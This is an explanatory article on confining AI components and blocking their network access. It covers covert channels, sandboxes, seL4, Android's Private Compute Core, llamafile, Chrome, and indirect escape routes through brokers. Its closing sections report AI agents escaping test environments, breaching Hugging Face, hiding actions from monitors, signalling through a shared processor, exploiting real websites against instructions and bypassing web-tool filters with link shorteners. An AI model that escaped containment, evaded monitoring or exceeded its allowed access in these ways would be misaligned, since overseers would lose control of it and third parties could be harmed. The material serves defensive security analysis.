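A confined program cannot leak information if it calls no other program and keeps no memory between calls. Lampson considered this isolation impractical, because even a seemingly harmless request to the operating system can carry a signal. His more practical rule is that every program the confined one calls must be either confined or trusted. Removing an AI component's network access is therefore not enough, because the user still has to trust every service it can call on the same machine that is not under the same restriction.

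He proposed that the customer decide in advance what an observer will see of the bill and the computer's speed. For the bill, the supplier publishes a price formula and the customer works out the amount. An inference component could similarly return every answer after exactly ten seconds, however long the calculation took, so that the timing carries no information. This slows the component down. Accepting some leakage and limiting its rate would slow it less.

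Lampson thought the operating system could block each channel once somebody had identified it, but doubted that any rigorous method would find them all in a system of even moderate complexity. This makes it hard to show that a component has no way to pass information out. An engineer can show that it has no way to open a connection, because the operations for that are known, but there are many more ways to influence something that another program can observe.

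### Noninterference

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined the idea precisely in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). They compared what an observer sees in two situations instead of listing channels. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does changes what the second group sees. SRI, the research institute where the theory originated, applies the same definition to security domains, which may be programs instead of people.

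Noninterference holds if, for every possible sequence of commands from everybody on the system, the second group would see the same outputs if the first group's commands were deleted.

Suppose a machine with no network card runs a language model for two departments, Legal and Sales, and neither can read the other's files. The machine numbers all jobs in a single series. Sales submits a job and gets number 5. If Legal then submits three jobs, the next job from Sales gets number 9. If Legal had submitted nothing, it would have got number 6. Legal's jobs change what Sales sees, so Legal interferes with Sales. A hostile program in Legal could use this to send Sales a message, submitting one extra job for a 1 and none for a 0. Giving each department its own series of numbers closes this channel.

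The definition covers every channel that appears in the outputs of the model of the system, including ones nobody has thought of. However, if the model leaves out how long a job takes, a result about the model does not cover timing. Purdue's *Noninterference* lecture slides also separate the model, which describes the system, from the policy, which states what security requires.

An AI component cannot satisfy complete noninterference, because its answers are supposed to affect what the user sees. The useful requirement is that the component affects other people only through that user. Noninterference is defined by comparing two runs, so observing a single run cannot establish it.

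### Inspecting the program

One way to check a component is to list the functions it imports from outside itself. For a WebAssembly module, this list is strong evidence because the module has no other means of input or output. According to wazero, another runtime, the required imports are part of the module's binary file, so a reviewer can print the list quickly.

If the module's list of imports isn't empty, the reviewer also has to examine the host program, because an import specifies only a name and a type. An imported function called "log" might write its text to a file or send it to a server. WebAssembly's *Security* notes that each module is subject to the security policies of its host program.

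For an ordinary Linux program, the same list is much weaker evidence. If `socket` is missing, the program doesn't import that function from a shared library. But the developer may have compiled a networking library into the program, where it wouldn't appear as an import. The program may also make the system call directly or load another library while running.

A dependency list names the libraries and other packages that a program is built from. It can reveal an unexpected networking library, or one with a known flaw, but it doesn't show whether the program ever uses that library, and it misses plug-ins that users add later. Nearly every program also depends on the standard C library, which includes `socket`, so a search of all dependencies for network code will almost always find some.

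A shorter list is more useful. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, recommends starting from an empty container image and adding only the libraries that the program needs. Somebody then has to audit what the image contains.

### Watching it run

A system-call trace records each request that a program makes to the kernel, including direct calls that a list of imports would miss. On Linux, strace prints these calls, and a seccomp filter can also log each call while allowing it. The trace includes failed calls, so a tester can disconnect the machine from the network and still see the program's attempts to connect.

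Requests that go through io_uring don't appear as separate system calls, so a trace that shows io_uring in use needs further checking. Traces also vary between machines. According to the Linux kernel documentation, some calls run entirely inside the process on one machine and become real system calls on another, so a trace from a single machine may be incomplete. The main limitation is that a trace covers only what the program did during that run.

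The tester can also watch the network, preferably from a separate device such as a router, because an attacker who controls the computer could hide packets from tools running on it. This catches traffic from every program on the machine, including a broker. The tester has to watch every interface, though, because a capture of the wired connection won't show Bluetooth traffic.

A vendor's own test is even weaker evidence. Isartor is a gateway between applications and language models that answers repeated questions from a cache. Isartor's *Air-Gapped / Offline Deployment* describes a command that prints "Zero hidden telemetry connections: ✓ VERIFIED" and an automated test that runs with every code change. The test exercises the code paths that the offline setting controls, and the page limits its "zero-phone-home guarantee" to network paths that Isartor manages. A compliance table on the same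 page claims a hard block on all outbound connections, but a setting that works inside the application can support only the narrower guarantee.

### Why silence is weak evidence

According to the same page, leaving out the key for the external model does not stop the Isartor gateway from trying to contact it when a question isn't in the cache. This can make a test misleading. If a tester leaves out the key, doesn't turn on offline mode, and repeats only questions that the cache already holds, the test will show no connection attempts, but the first new question from a real user will trigger one.

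A test covers only some of the states a program can reach, so passing it does not prove that the program never connects. Suppose a program connects with probability p each time it runs, independently of other runs. The chance of seeing no connection in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent when p is larger than about 3/n. After 1,000 runs without a connection, the tester can therefore rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about 3 in 1,000. If a million people each run the program once a day, it could still make about 3,000 connections a day.

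Even that calculation assumes that the test resembles real use, and more runs of the same kind can't make up for a difference. Malicious code can stay inactive until a certain date, until a particular phrase appears in a prompt, or until it no longer detects a tracing tool. An attacker who exploits a memory error deliberately puts the program into a state that no ordinary test would reach.

A reviewer can demonstrate that a component has no path to a network by listing the operations available to it and showing that none of them leads to one. This argument covers inputs that nobody has tried, because it doesn't depend on the input. It can still be wrong if the list is incomplete or a layer beneath the component has a flaw, but then the error is in a stated assumption that somebody else can check.

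Testing is still worthwhile because a single unexpected packet disproves the claim that the component can't reach the network, and checking for one takes little effort. A better test checks the sandbox itself by running a deliberately hostile program in it that tries every kind of socket, IPv4 and IPv6, io_uring and any descriptors it has inherited. If every attempt fails, that is evidence that other programs in the sandbox can't reach the network either, including an inference program under an attacker's control. The evidence is limited because the program tries only the methods the tester thought of.

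### Checking that the right program is running

Reviewers usually read source code, but a computer runs the binary that a compiler produces from it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the build environment an "extremely fruitful target", because an attacker there can add code that no reviewer of the source will see. They cite a 2016 security talk that showed a vendor distributing build tools over an unencrypted connection, so anyone with sufficient access to the network could have replaced the tools.

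A reproducible build lets others check that a binary came from a particular source. The developer sets up the build so that the same source always produces an identical file. One party publishes the binary, and others build it themselves and compare the results. Every step has to be reproducible, including the packaging of the finished image. If that isn't possible, analysts can use specialised tools to compare the binary with the source, but this takes more work and judgement.

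A matching build shows that the binary came from the published source and the chosen tools. It does not show that the source lacks network code, so somebody still has to read the source. If all the parties use the same compromised compiler, their builds will match even though each contains code the compiler added.

Remote attestation lets a user check what is running on someone else's computer. The hardware computes hashes (short fingerprints) of the program, the operating system and the machine's startup steps. It signs them with a key that is supposed never to leave the hardware, and the user compares them with the expected values. If the build is reproducible, the user can compute the expected hashes from source code they have read.

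Attestation identifies the program a machine is running, provided the hardware measures the program correctly and keeps its key secret. It does not show what the program does. In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, inference runs in an enclave, a part of the machine that even the operating system's kernel cannot read. The enclave's only route to the outside is a predefined tunnel to the host computer. Attestation can confirm that the intended enclave is running, but the code inside can decrypt the weights and could send them through the tunnel, so the parties also have to audit the code.

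A fingerprint taken at start-up also does not show what happens later. In the takeover example, the attacker changes the program's memory after it has started, so a new attestation that repeats the start-up measurements would still give the expected values.

### Formal proof

The strongest method is a mathematical proof that a computer checks step by step. The best-known example for an operating system is the proof of seL4, a microkernel, so drivers and the network stack run as separate programs outside it. seL4 controls access through capabilities of the kind Dennis and Van Horn proposed.

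According to seL4, the proofs show that the kernel's code does exactly what its specification describes. For some configurations, they also show that one program cannot change another's data or learn from it without authorisation. The developer can specify which component gets which capabilities, and on some platforms a verified program sets up the system to match. A reviewer can check that description for a path from the inference component to the network driver. If there is none, the proofs rule out a kernel flaw that would open one, as long as their assumptions hold.

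Those assumptions are unusually explicit. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the correctness of about 340 lines of assembly code in the ARM version and about 1,200 lines of start-up code, and that the hardware works correctly. The confidentiality proof covers signals that programs might send each other through storage inside the kernel, but not through timing. Whether Lampson's file-lock trick worked on such a system would depend on the file service, a program outside the kernel that the proof doesn't cover. His trick with the computer's speed would still be possible.

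seL4's proof holds only if devices with direct memory access (DMA), which can read and write the computer's memory without going through the processor, are absent or don't misbehave. According to the seL4 project, these devices' drivers must be formally verified for the proof to carry over. NICTA (2013), the Australian research organisation behind seL4, presented a noninterference theorem for the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code that required DMA to be disabled. This matters particularly for AI because graphics processors, which run most large models, use DMA to load weights and data, and their drivers are far larger than seL4 itself. The guarantee is therefore much easier to obtain for a small model on an ordinary processor.

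seL4's record supports the method within those limits. The project reports no functional correctness defects in the verified code since the proof was completed in 2009, despite continuous testing and more than a decade of deployment. Over the same period, the developers did find defects in unverified configurations and in every kind of code that the proofs assume is correct, including the start-up code. These are the project's own reports, but the contrast would be hard to explain if the proof had no effect.

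A proof also applies only to the version of the code that was verified. Researchers had formally verified the rules Cranelift uses to translate WebAssembly into machine instructions, yet one of the two critical flaws of April 2026 was in those rules. According to the Bytecode Alliance, version 32 of Wasmtime had changed the rules, and nobody had updated the formal model to match. After the team updated the model, the verification flagged the bug. The maintainers now plan to run the verification automatically on every change to the rules.

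## How do phones and local programs run AI components without network access?

Android, the program llamafile and Chrome can each run a model in a process with some or all of its network access removed, while the rest of the device stays online. None has a proof like seL4's. They differ in what removes the access, when, and how the access could return.

### Android's Private Compute Core

Some phone features need to see or hear nearly everything the user does. Live Caption transcribes any speech the phone plays, Now Playing listens for music in the room, and Smart Reply reads messages on the screen to suggest answers. Since Android 12, these features have run in the Private Compute Core, an isolated environment inside the operating system. Google's paper *Private Compute Core Architecture* (2022) describes the design.

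On Google's Pixel phones, the features belong to one package (an app or system component that the phone installs as a unit) called Android System Intelligence. It has more than fifty permissions on its list, including ones for the camera, microphone, location, contacts and call log. The list includes permission to read text messages but not to send them, and it doesn't include the INTERNET permission.

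Google removed the package's INTERNET permission so that outsiders could verify the company's claims about what data reaches the network. When the package could connect anywhere, checking those claims would have required reading its source code, which Google doesn't publish. Now an operating system policy blocks the package from connecting.

The lack of network permission would achieve little if Android System Intelligence could pass its data to an ordinary app that has that permission. Android therefore lets Android System Intelligence exchange data directly only with listed packages, and blocks direct requests to or from any others. The list in the 2022 paper has seven entries: Bluetooth, the stores for contacts and phone data, two media packages, the system's user interface, and Private Compute Services. Other exchanges have to go through the Android framework, whose source code is public.

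The INTERNET permission doesn't cover Bluetooth, and Android System Intelligence has separate permissions to scan for and connect to Bluetooth devices. So it has no direct internet access, but it could still send data to a nearby device.

### The broker

The Private Compute Core can't do entirely without a connection, because its models need updates and Google wants to know how well its features work. Private Compute Services has network access and acts as the broker. It offers a few narrow services instead of connecting to any address the caller names.

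One of them only downloads models, which must be specified in advance and be the same for all users. Another, private information retrieval, lets a phone look up an entry in a server's database without revealing which one. In the simplest version, the phone sends an encrypted number for every entry: 1 for the entry it wants and 0 for the others. The encryption is homomorphic, so the server can calculate with the numbers without decrypting them. It multiplies each entry by its number and adds the results. The sum is an encrypted copy of the wanted entry that only the phone can read.

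In federated learning and federated analytics, a server sends phones a computation, each phone runs it on its own data, and only the results go back. A protocol called secure aggregation hides the individual results from the server. Suppose phones A, B and C have the counts 3, 5 and 4. Each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its count and the other subtracts. If the numbers are 10 for A and B, 20 for A and C, and 7 for B and C, then A reports 33, B reports 2 and C reports −23. The server adds these up and gets 12, the correct total, because the random numbers cancel out. The real protocol uses much larger random numbers, and a total may cover thousands of phones.

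Suppose Google has trained a better speech model for Live Caption. Android System Intelligence can't download the file itself, so it sends a request to Private Compute Services, which is on its list. Private Compute Services downloads the model over an encrypted web connection and passes it back, and Android System Intelligence loads it. The download reveals to the server the phone's internet address and which model it requested. Since everyone gets the same file, the request doesn't need to contain anything about what the user has been listening to.

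### One suggested reply

A smart reply needs no network connection, but it does need text from outside the keyboard. Suppose a user has just looked up an address in one app, and a friend asks for it in another. When the messaging app displays the question, Android's Content Capture interface passes the text on the screen to Android System Intelligence, and the model suggests the address as a reply. Content Capture does this only for apps on an approved list, and the user, the app's developer or a company's administrator can prevent it. Android System Intelligence keeps the captured text only in memory and deletes it after a short time.

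The suggestion has to appear on the keyboard, an ordinary app that may have network access. Android System Intelligence therefore draws the suggestion itself, and Android displays it within the keyboard without letting the keyboard read it. The text leaves the Private Compute Core only if the user taps the suggestion.

Even so, the keyboard has access to the number of suggestions on display and the letters the user has typed. If suggestions that didn't match those letters kept disappearing, a hostile keyboard could use the count to guess the hidden text letter by letter. The feature therefore stops filtering suggestions after a few keystrokes.

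### AICore, Gemini Nano and the design in 2026

Gemini Nano, Google's language model for phones, runs in a system service called AICore. According to *An introduction to privacy and safety for Gemini Nano* (Zhang and Couque, 2024), AICore follows the rules of the Private Compute Core. AICore has no direct internet access, gets its models through Private Compute Services, and can interact only with a few other packages that follow the same rules. When a keyboard offers replies written by Gemini Nano, the code that reads the conversation runs in a sandbox and calls the model for the keyboard.

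Google's developer documentation adds that the list of permitted packages can change only with a full operating system update, so an update to AICore alone can't widen it. AICore also handles each request separately and keeps no record of the input or the answer.

Google's documentation still described AICore in the same terms in March 2026. *About Android AICore* lists scam detection, translation and speech recognition among the features AICore supports on Android 14 and later. After a model update, the phone keeps the old model for up to three days so that it can switch back without downloading gigabytes again.

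Google's rules for phone makers have become stricter. The Android 12 rules recommended that packages handling captured screen content not have the INTERNET permission, but required this only for packages in certain system roles. The Android 17 rules cover data that a phone captures without the user's clear intent or a visible indicator. The phone must process this data in a protected environment that "MUST NOT have direct internet access". The data may leave only through an approved system service that follows the same rules, or through a designated gateway package.

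Under the same rules, phone makers can now process this data in the cloud, on servers designed to hide it from the company that runs them. Google's *Private AI Compute* describes one such service, which uses encryption and attestation. 9to5Google reports that Magic Cue, which suggests information during chats and calls, now uses cloud models as well as Gemini Nano, and that the Pixel's Recorder app uses the cloud to summarise transcripts in more languages.

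However, Google promises on its AICore page that summaries happen entirely on the phone. The two statements are compatible because the promise covers only the work that AICore does. AICore is still offline, but some of the features around it no longer are. To find out whether the cloud was involved, a Recorder user has to enable Android's developer options and find a network log several menus deep in the settings.

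### A closed component with an open exit

Google argues that outsiders can check the Private Compute Core even though they can't read the code of Android System Intelligence. Data can leave only through the Android framework or Private Compute Services, and the code for both is public. In 2022, Google invited outsiders to inspect the code of Private Compute Services and report back. If the argument holds, reviewers can check how data leaves by reading only the public code, and they don't have to start again when Google changes the closed code.

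This is a considerable advantage over a closed app with full network access. However, it relies on the operating system to block every other way for data to leave. A flaw in the kernel could let Android System Intelligence bypass both the permission system and the list of packages. Data could also leave through the other packages on that list, such as Bluetooth.

The public code is also not enough to check how data is used. Google's paper describes only the core of Private Compute Services as open source. For Smart Reply, the public code contains a policy on what data federated analytics may use, but closed code enforces it. A reviewer can therefore read the policy without knowing whether Android System Intelligence follows it. Watching the network traffic doesn't help, because secure aggregation hides each phone's contribution from observers as well as from the server.

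The phone also has to run the code that the reviewer read. Android System Intelligence receives updates separately from the operating system, and Android checks the signature on each one, which stops someone without the signing key from replacing the package. But as Help Net Security's *Google expands Android Binary Transparency to counter supply chain attacks* points out, an insider or someone who stole the key could also produce a valid signature. A new version could also request the INTERNET permission. Google's rules forbid this, but catching a violation depends on someone checking the installed package's permissions, which anyone can do.

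In 2026, Google expanded a public log meant to expose secret updates. In *Binaries Under Doormats*, davek explains that the log now covers privileged apps that update separately from the system image. If a Google-signed app released after 1 May 2026 isn't in the log, Google didn't release it as production software. Such a log combines the fingerprints of all its entries into a single fingerprint, so nobody can change or remove an entry unnoticed. Google once added a faulty test entry to its log for system services, which remains because Google can't delete it.

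A special version sent to one person's phone would therefore be either missing from the log or visible to everyone. But the log doesn't show what an app does, and nobody outside Google can rebuild a closed-source package and compare the result.

Google writes the closed component, the broker and much of the operating system, and it signs the updates. The design removes much of the risk from a careless product team, because a mistake in one feature can no longer send the screen's contents straight to a server. If a user distrusts Google itself, the design helps mainly by making cheating easier to detect.

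### Giving up access: pledge and llamafile

A program can also take away its own network access. On OpenBSD, a Unix-like operating system, it can do this with the `pledge` system call. The program lists the groups of operations it still needs, called promises, and the kernel refuses the others. Later calls can shorten the list, but according to OpenBSD's *pledge* manual page, "abilities can never be regained". This suits a program that needs more access while starting up than afterwards.

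The programmer justine (2022) brought `pledge` to Linux by building it on seccomp, the system-call filter. A seccomp filter written by hand is a long series of numeric comparisons and jumps. With `pledge`, the single line `pledge("stdio rpath", 0)` limits a program to basic operations and reading files.

llamafile, which packs a model and a version of llama.cpp into one executable file, uses this method. Mozilla.ai's *Security* page for llamafile describes the sequence for its server on Linux. If the user has asked for a model from the internet, llamafile downloads it first. It then calls `pledge` with three promises, `stdio`, `rpath` and `anet`. From then on, the server can answer connections from other programs, such as a chat window, but can't open one itself. It also can't write files or start other programs, apart from writing to certain folders for saved state if the user has asked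 for that.

Whether any of this applies depends on how and where llamafile runs.

| How llamafile runs | Network restriction |
|---|---|
| Server on Linux, without a GPU (graphics processor) | Can accept connections but not open them |
| Server on OpenBSD | Can still open connections |
| Command-line or chat mode on Linux or OpenBSD, without a GPU | No network access |
| Server with remote inference, server-side tools or the MCP proxy | Can open connections |
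| Any mode with a GPU | None |
| Default start, with chat and server in one process | None |
| macOS, Windows and other BSD systems | None |
| Any system, with the option `--unsecure` | None |

In the OpenBSD row, the server uses the promise `inet` instead of `anet`. On Linux, llamafile switches to `inet` when a feature has to connect to another machine. So the server has no ban on outgoing connections on OpenBSD, even though `pledge` originated there. According to *Supported Systems*, another page of the documentation, the only OpenBSD versions that llamafile runs on are 7.0 to 7.4.

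Most llamafile users will probably never run it with the restriction on. It is off on Macs and Windows machines and with the simplest start command. It is also off whenever llamafile uses a GPU, because the drivers need access to devices that none of the promises cover. Mozilla.ai describes GPU use as the common case in production. When it uses a GPU, llamafile writes a notice to its log and keeps running, so an owner who relies on the restriction has to read the log. On Linux, the owner can also check `/proc/<PID>/status`, where `<PID>` is the process number. The line `Seccomp: 2` shows that a filter is active but not what it blocks.

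Where the filter applies, its value depends on how the attacker got in. An attacker who takes over the server through a tampered file can't open a connection, as in the earlier takeover example with a system-call filter. An attacker who exploits a flaw in how the server handles web requests already has a connection to it, so the hijacked server can put stolen data in its reply. By default, the server can read every file that the user's account can, including private keys. The option `--confine-reads` limits it to a few folders, such as the one that contains the weights.

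OpenBSD responds to a forbidden call by ending the process, which the owner may notice. On Linux, llamafile instead sets the filter to return an ordinary permission error, so the attacker's code can keep running and try something else.

A more basic weakness is that llamafile restricts itself, so someone who distributes a malicious version can leave out the call to `pledge`. Mozilla.ai acknowledges this and suggests running an untrusted llamafile inside another sandbox, such as a virtual machine.

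### A model process inside the browser

Chrome also runs Gemini Nano on desktop computers, and websites can use it, for example to summarise text. The first time a website requests this, Chrome tests the computer's graphics processor and downloads a suitable version of the model, as Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* explains. Thurrott's *Google Clarifies How Chrome’s Built-In AI Features Use Local Storage* covers Google's response to reports that the browser had quietly downloaded up to 4 GB.

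Chrome downloads the model, so the process that runs it doesn't need a network connection. *Looking Inside Chromium’s On-Device AI Stack* (2026), by an engineer at Island, another browser company, reports that Chrome starts this process separately as the On-Device Model Service, and that the operating system's sandbox blocks its network access and limits the files it can reach. The code that executes the model isn't part of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, so outsiders can't read it.

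The sandbox guards against a website that takes over the model process. It isn't meant to hide text or summaries from a website that requests a summary, since that website already has the text, receives the summary, and can send both anywhere. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* explain that the code that runs models is written in languages prone to memory errors, so it needs a sandbox when it processes complex data from untrusted sources. The guidelines also tell developers to assume that an attacker who controls any of a model's input controls all of its output.

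The evidence that the restriction applies on every system is weaker. Chromium's *Unsandboxed Processes by Platform* lists the model process as unsandboxed on Android and on Linux other than ChromeOS. That table was last updated for version 128. Code added since then prepares a sandbox for the process on Linux (Chromium, 2025), so the Linux entry may be out of date.

On Windows, code from Chromium (2020) puts the model process in an app container, a Windows sandbox that has no network access by default, though other code determines any exceptions. According to a comment in the same file, a stricter setting would break Direct3D, the Windows graphics interface. Graphics drivers thus weaken this sandbox too, but less than in llamafile, where they switch the sandbox off.

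### Who takes the access away

| Design | Who removes network access | When | How it can return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private Compute Core | Google leaves out the permission, and Android enforces this | Before installation | A new version declares the permission, or a system update changes the rules |
| llamafile | The program itself | During start-up, after any download | Not in the same process, but the next start can skip the restriction |
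| Chrome | The browser, through the operating system's sandbox | When it starts the model process | A new version changes the sandbox, or someone starts Chrome with the sandbox switched off |

A restriction that a program puts on itself protects only against what happens afterwards. It helps if a trustworthy llamafile later reads a malicious prompt or model file, but not if the program was malicious from the start. Android and Chrome restrict the component from outside, so the restriction doesn't depend on how the component behaves. Instead, the user has to trust whoever imposes it, and in both cases that party is online and can replace the component with an update.

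llamafile has full network access while it downloads a model, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in the download code gets that access too. In the Private Compute Core and Chrome, a separate process downloads the model, and the process that runs it doesn't need a connection even during startup. A llamafile user can get the same separation by downloading the model with another program and then starting llamafile from the saved file.

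## Why can a system with its internet connection blocked still have a way out?

Google built Android's broker, Private Compute Services, deliberately, but many networks also contain brokers that nobody planned. A program behind a firewall usually still has to install software, look up addresses and record what it does, and the services it uses for these tasks often have their own internet connections.

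Blocking a component's own internet connection does not change its indirect reach, which is everything it could reach through the services it is allowed to contact.

### A sandbox with four permitted services

Suppose a company runs a model that writes code and tests it in a sandbox. A firewall blocks all traffic from the sandbox to the internet but lets the sandbox contact four services on the company's own network.

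| Service | What the sandbox needs it for | Why the service connects to the outside |
|---|---|---|
| Package mirror | Installing software libraries | It downloads packages it doesn't have yet |
| Name server | Turning names into network addresses | It queries other name servers about names it doesn't know |
| Logging service | Recording what the program did | It sends the records to a monitoring company |
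| Login service | Proving which account is making a request | It checks accounts with an outside identity provider |

These connections form a graph in which each machine is a point and each permitted connection is an arrow. The firewall rule deletes only the arrow that runs directly from the sandbox to the internet. Four two-step routes remain, such as sandbox → package mirror → internet. The rule doesn't apply to the second step because the mirror sends those packets from its own address.

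An arrow only means that one machine can send requests to another. Whether the sandbox can use the whole route depends on what the service does with a request. Some services normally pass data on. For example, when a name server queries another one, the name in the query is text that the sandbox chose. Other routes are usable only if someone has made a mistake. An administrator may have left the mirror able to download from any address instead of one approved collection, or the mirror's software may have a flaw that lets a caller run code on it. An attacker who uses such a flaw to take over the mirror can use every connection the mirror has.

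A mirror that fetches from any address the sandbox names makes the same mistake as Hardy's compiler.

The services may also contact each other. Suppose an engineer stops the sandbox from contacting the logging service, but the package mirror sends its own records there. The sandbox still has a route to the internet through the package mirror and then the logging service.

An engineer can find all such routes by listing everything the sandbox can contact, then everything those machines can contact, and so on until nothing new appears. If the internet is on the list, a route exists. This method treats every service as if an attacker already controlled it, so it exaggerates the immediate danger, but it works without knowing which services have flaws. It does require a complete list of connections, which is much harder to compile for a data centre than for five machines.

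### What each extra service adds

Suppose the sandbox is allowed to contact ten services, and each has a 5 per cent chance of an exploitable flaw that leads to the internet. If the chances are independent, the probability that none has such a flaw is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, so the probability that at least one does is about 40 per cent. The figures are invented, but they make it possible to compare ways of reducing the risk.

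| Arrangement | Chance of at least one way out |
|---|---|
| Ten services, 5% each | 40% |
| Ten services, 2.5% each | 22% |
| Five services, 5% each | 23% |
| Ten services, with two 5% flaws needed on each route | 2.5% |
| No service with an outside connection | This route does not exist |

Halving the number of connected services reduces the risk about as much as halving the chance that each one has a flaw. Adding a second barrier to every route reduces it far more. If no services are connected, software quality doesn't matter for this route, because there is nothing to exploit.

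It is doubtful that different services are independent, because they often share code. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI's testing agents found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool used by the web software Node.js, Bun and Envoy. An attacker could exploit the flaw by sending malicious data to run code on the affected system. Several services in a data centre could easily contain the same version of Brotli.

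If each of ten services has a 5 per cent chance of a flaw, the chance of at least one way out is between 5 and 50 per cent, however the flaws are related. It is 5 per cent if either all the services have the flaw or none does, although all ten fail together when the flaw is present. It is 50 per cent if no two services ever have a flaw at the same time. Shared code weakens the two-barrier arrangement most. If one flaw defeats both barriers on a route, the second barrier adds nothing, and the chance of at least one way out can rise from 2.5 to 40 per cent.

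The 5 per cent also depends on how hard somebody looks for a flaw in the service, and OpenAI looked very hard in 2026.

### OpenAI's incidents in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. On 20 September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment OpenAI had meant to be offline. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* describes both as failures of a boundary the company had relied on.

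The environment in use during the July incident resembled the graph above. OpenAI says it disabled internet access for some tasks but let the sandboxes contact Artifactory, a third-party product that supplies software packages, so that models could install what they needed. Artifactory is the package mirror in the table. Such a sandbox has no direct internet access, but whether it is really offline depends on Artifactory and everything Artifactory can contact.

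Other incidents that summer had simpler causes. According to OpenAI, Irregular, a company that tests models for it, misconfigured an exercise and left the public internet reachable, although the models had been told they had no access. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its agents internet access on purpose, to match what a human attacker would have. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that in a few runs the agents used that access against real systems. Both cases involved a direct connection rather than indirect reach, so a working block would have made a difference.

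### The offline world

On 23 October, OpenAI announced in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that its frontier models, the most capable ones it builds, now train without live internet access. They practise on what the company calls an offline world, a large collection of web pages that OpenAI saved and indexed for the models to search and browse.

The models can still use browsers, operate a computer, run code and, where OpenAI has authorised it, communicate with other agents. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* adds that the restriction will last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", though OpenAI didn't describe those safeguards.

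In the graph, the copy replaces a point connected to the whole internet with one that has no outgoing connections. This works only if the copy never fetches a missing page on request. A cache that fetches what it lacks, as the Isartor gateway does when a question isn't stored, is still a broker because it passes requests to the outside.

A saved page can't take an order or create an account, so some tasks need a working imitation of a website. *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives an earlier example, the research project WebArena, which has its own shopping site, forum and software-development platform. After a model tries to create a code repository there, WebArena checks whether the repository exists.

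The same report describes the layers around the model on OpenAI's Linux machines. The innermost is a container, which limits the files and other programs that the model's code can reach. The container runs inside a lightweight virtual machine with its own kernel. Code that breaks out of the container reaches that kernel rather than the physical server's, and needs to exploit another flaw to get past the hypervisor. Firewalls around the server restrict its connections, and accounts and permissions control which cloud services it can use. OpenAI designed these outer controls for the case where a model has already taken over the server.

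### The connections that remained

When OpenAI disabled live internet access during training of advanced models, it kept some outside connections for metrics (measurements of how the machines are running), logging and authentication. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that the company believes complete isolation isn't feasible yet because some processes still need these connections. Logging and authentication also appear in the table of four services.

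To test the perimeter, OpenAI used its own models as attackers. According to 凤凰网, the company built a separate copy of the environment and gave the agents full control of the host machine, as if they had already broken out of the sandbox and evaded the monitoring. It also gave them source code, configuration files and documents about known vulnerabilities. TechCentral.ie reports that the whole exercise, which also covered the inner layers, used hundreds of billions of tokens.

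According to OpenAI, as quoted by Business Standard, "almost every one of these services" turned out to have a flaw through which the agents could reach the internet to some extent.

The test was deliberately harsh, so its result doesn't measure how likely a model is to get out during ordinary training, when it would first have to get through the container and the virtual machine without source code or a head start. The test does measure something close to what the earlier calculation put at 5 per cent, and for an attacker with a great deal of computing power and inside knowledge, the figure is nearer to 100 per cent than to 5.

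If each connected service has a 90 per cent chance of an exploitable flaw, reducing ten services to one still leaves a 90 per cent chance of a way out. Removing some services helps against a weak attacker, but against a strong one the owner has to remove the last connected service or put another barrier behind it.

In a statement that ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces, OpenAI said its agents had found "no route to the internet they could easily exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that are difficult to exploit or that set off an alarm. The agents did find ways to escape from virtual machines, and they found a way to pass messages to each other through a shared processor, which a firewall cannot block.

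### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI patched the flaws in the remaining services, tightened the network restrictions and informed the vendors. It also contributed fixes to the Linux kernel and to three open-source projects for running isolated programs: gVisor, Kata Containers and Moby, which Docker is built on. The patches remove the flaws that the agents found, but an unknown number of others may remain. According to TechCentral.ie, OpenAI itself warned that more capable models may discover new ones.

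Changes to the graph itself are likely to last longer. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it had removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced the permissions that programs hold permanently. It had also designed its network controls so that taking over one workload or one supporting service would not by itself give access to the internet, which is the two-barrier arrangement from the calculation. OpenAI had only started to put these requirements in place when the September incident happened, so the incident doesn't show whether the completed design would have worked.

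OpenAI also relies on monitoring, which can shorten how long a model uses a route out but doesn't close the route. In September, the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The new system also raised an alert when OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July through it. That alert came about 30 minutes after the agents had left the sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

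Thirty hours is plenty of time to stop an attack that takes days, but fifteen minutes is too long to protect a secret, since a password can be sent out in a fraction of a second. The replay is also a fairly easy test, because OpenAI already knew what had happened in July when it built the system.

METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that study AI safety, had also found weaknesses in the monitoring, including a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from it. OpenAI told them that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

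### Anthropic's restrictions

Anthropic decided to restrict internet access in its internal AI evaluations two weeks before OpenAI announced a similar decision. In a report published on 9 October, Anthropic said that its Claude models had exploited software flaws on real websites, some run by US government agencies, and submitted forms against instructions. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* summarises the report. Most of these models had internet access for their tasks, so the main problem was how they used that access, not how they got it.

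Some models used link-shortening services to get around the limits of their web tools. A short link contains the address of the shortening service, which redirects the visitor to another site. A filter that checks only the first address can therefore approve a visit it would have refused if it had checked the final address. In the graph, the shortening service is a permitted point with an arrow to nearly every site on the web.

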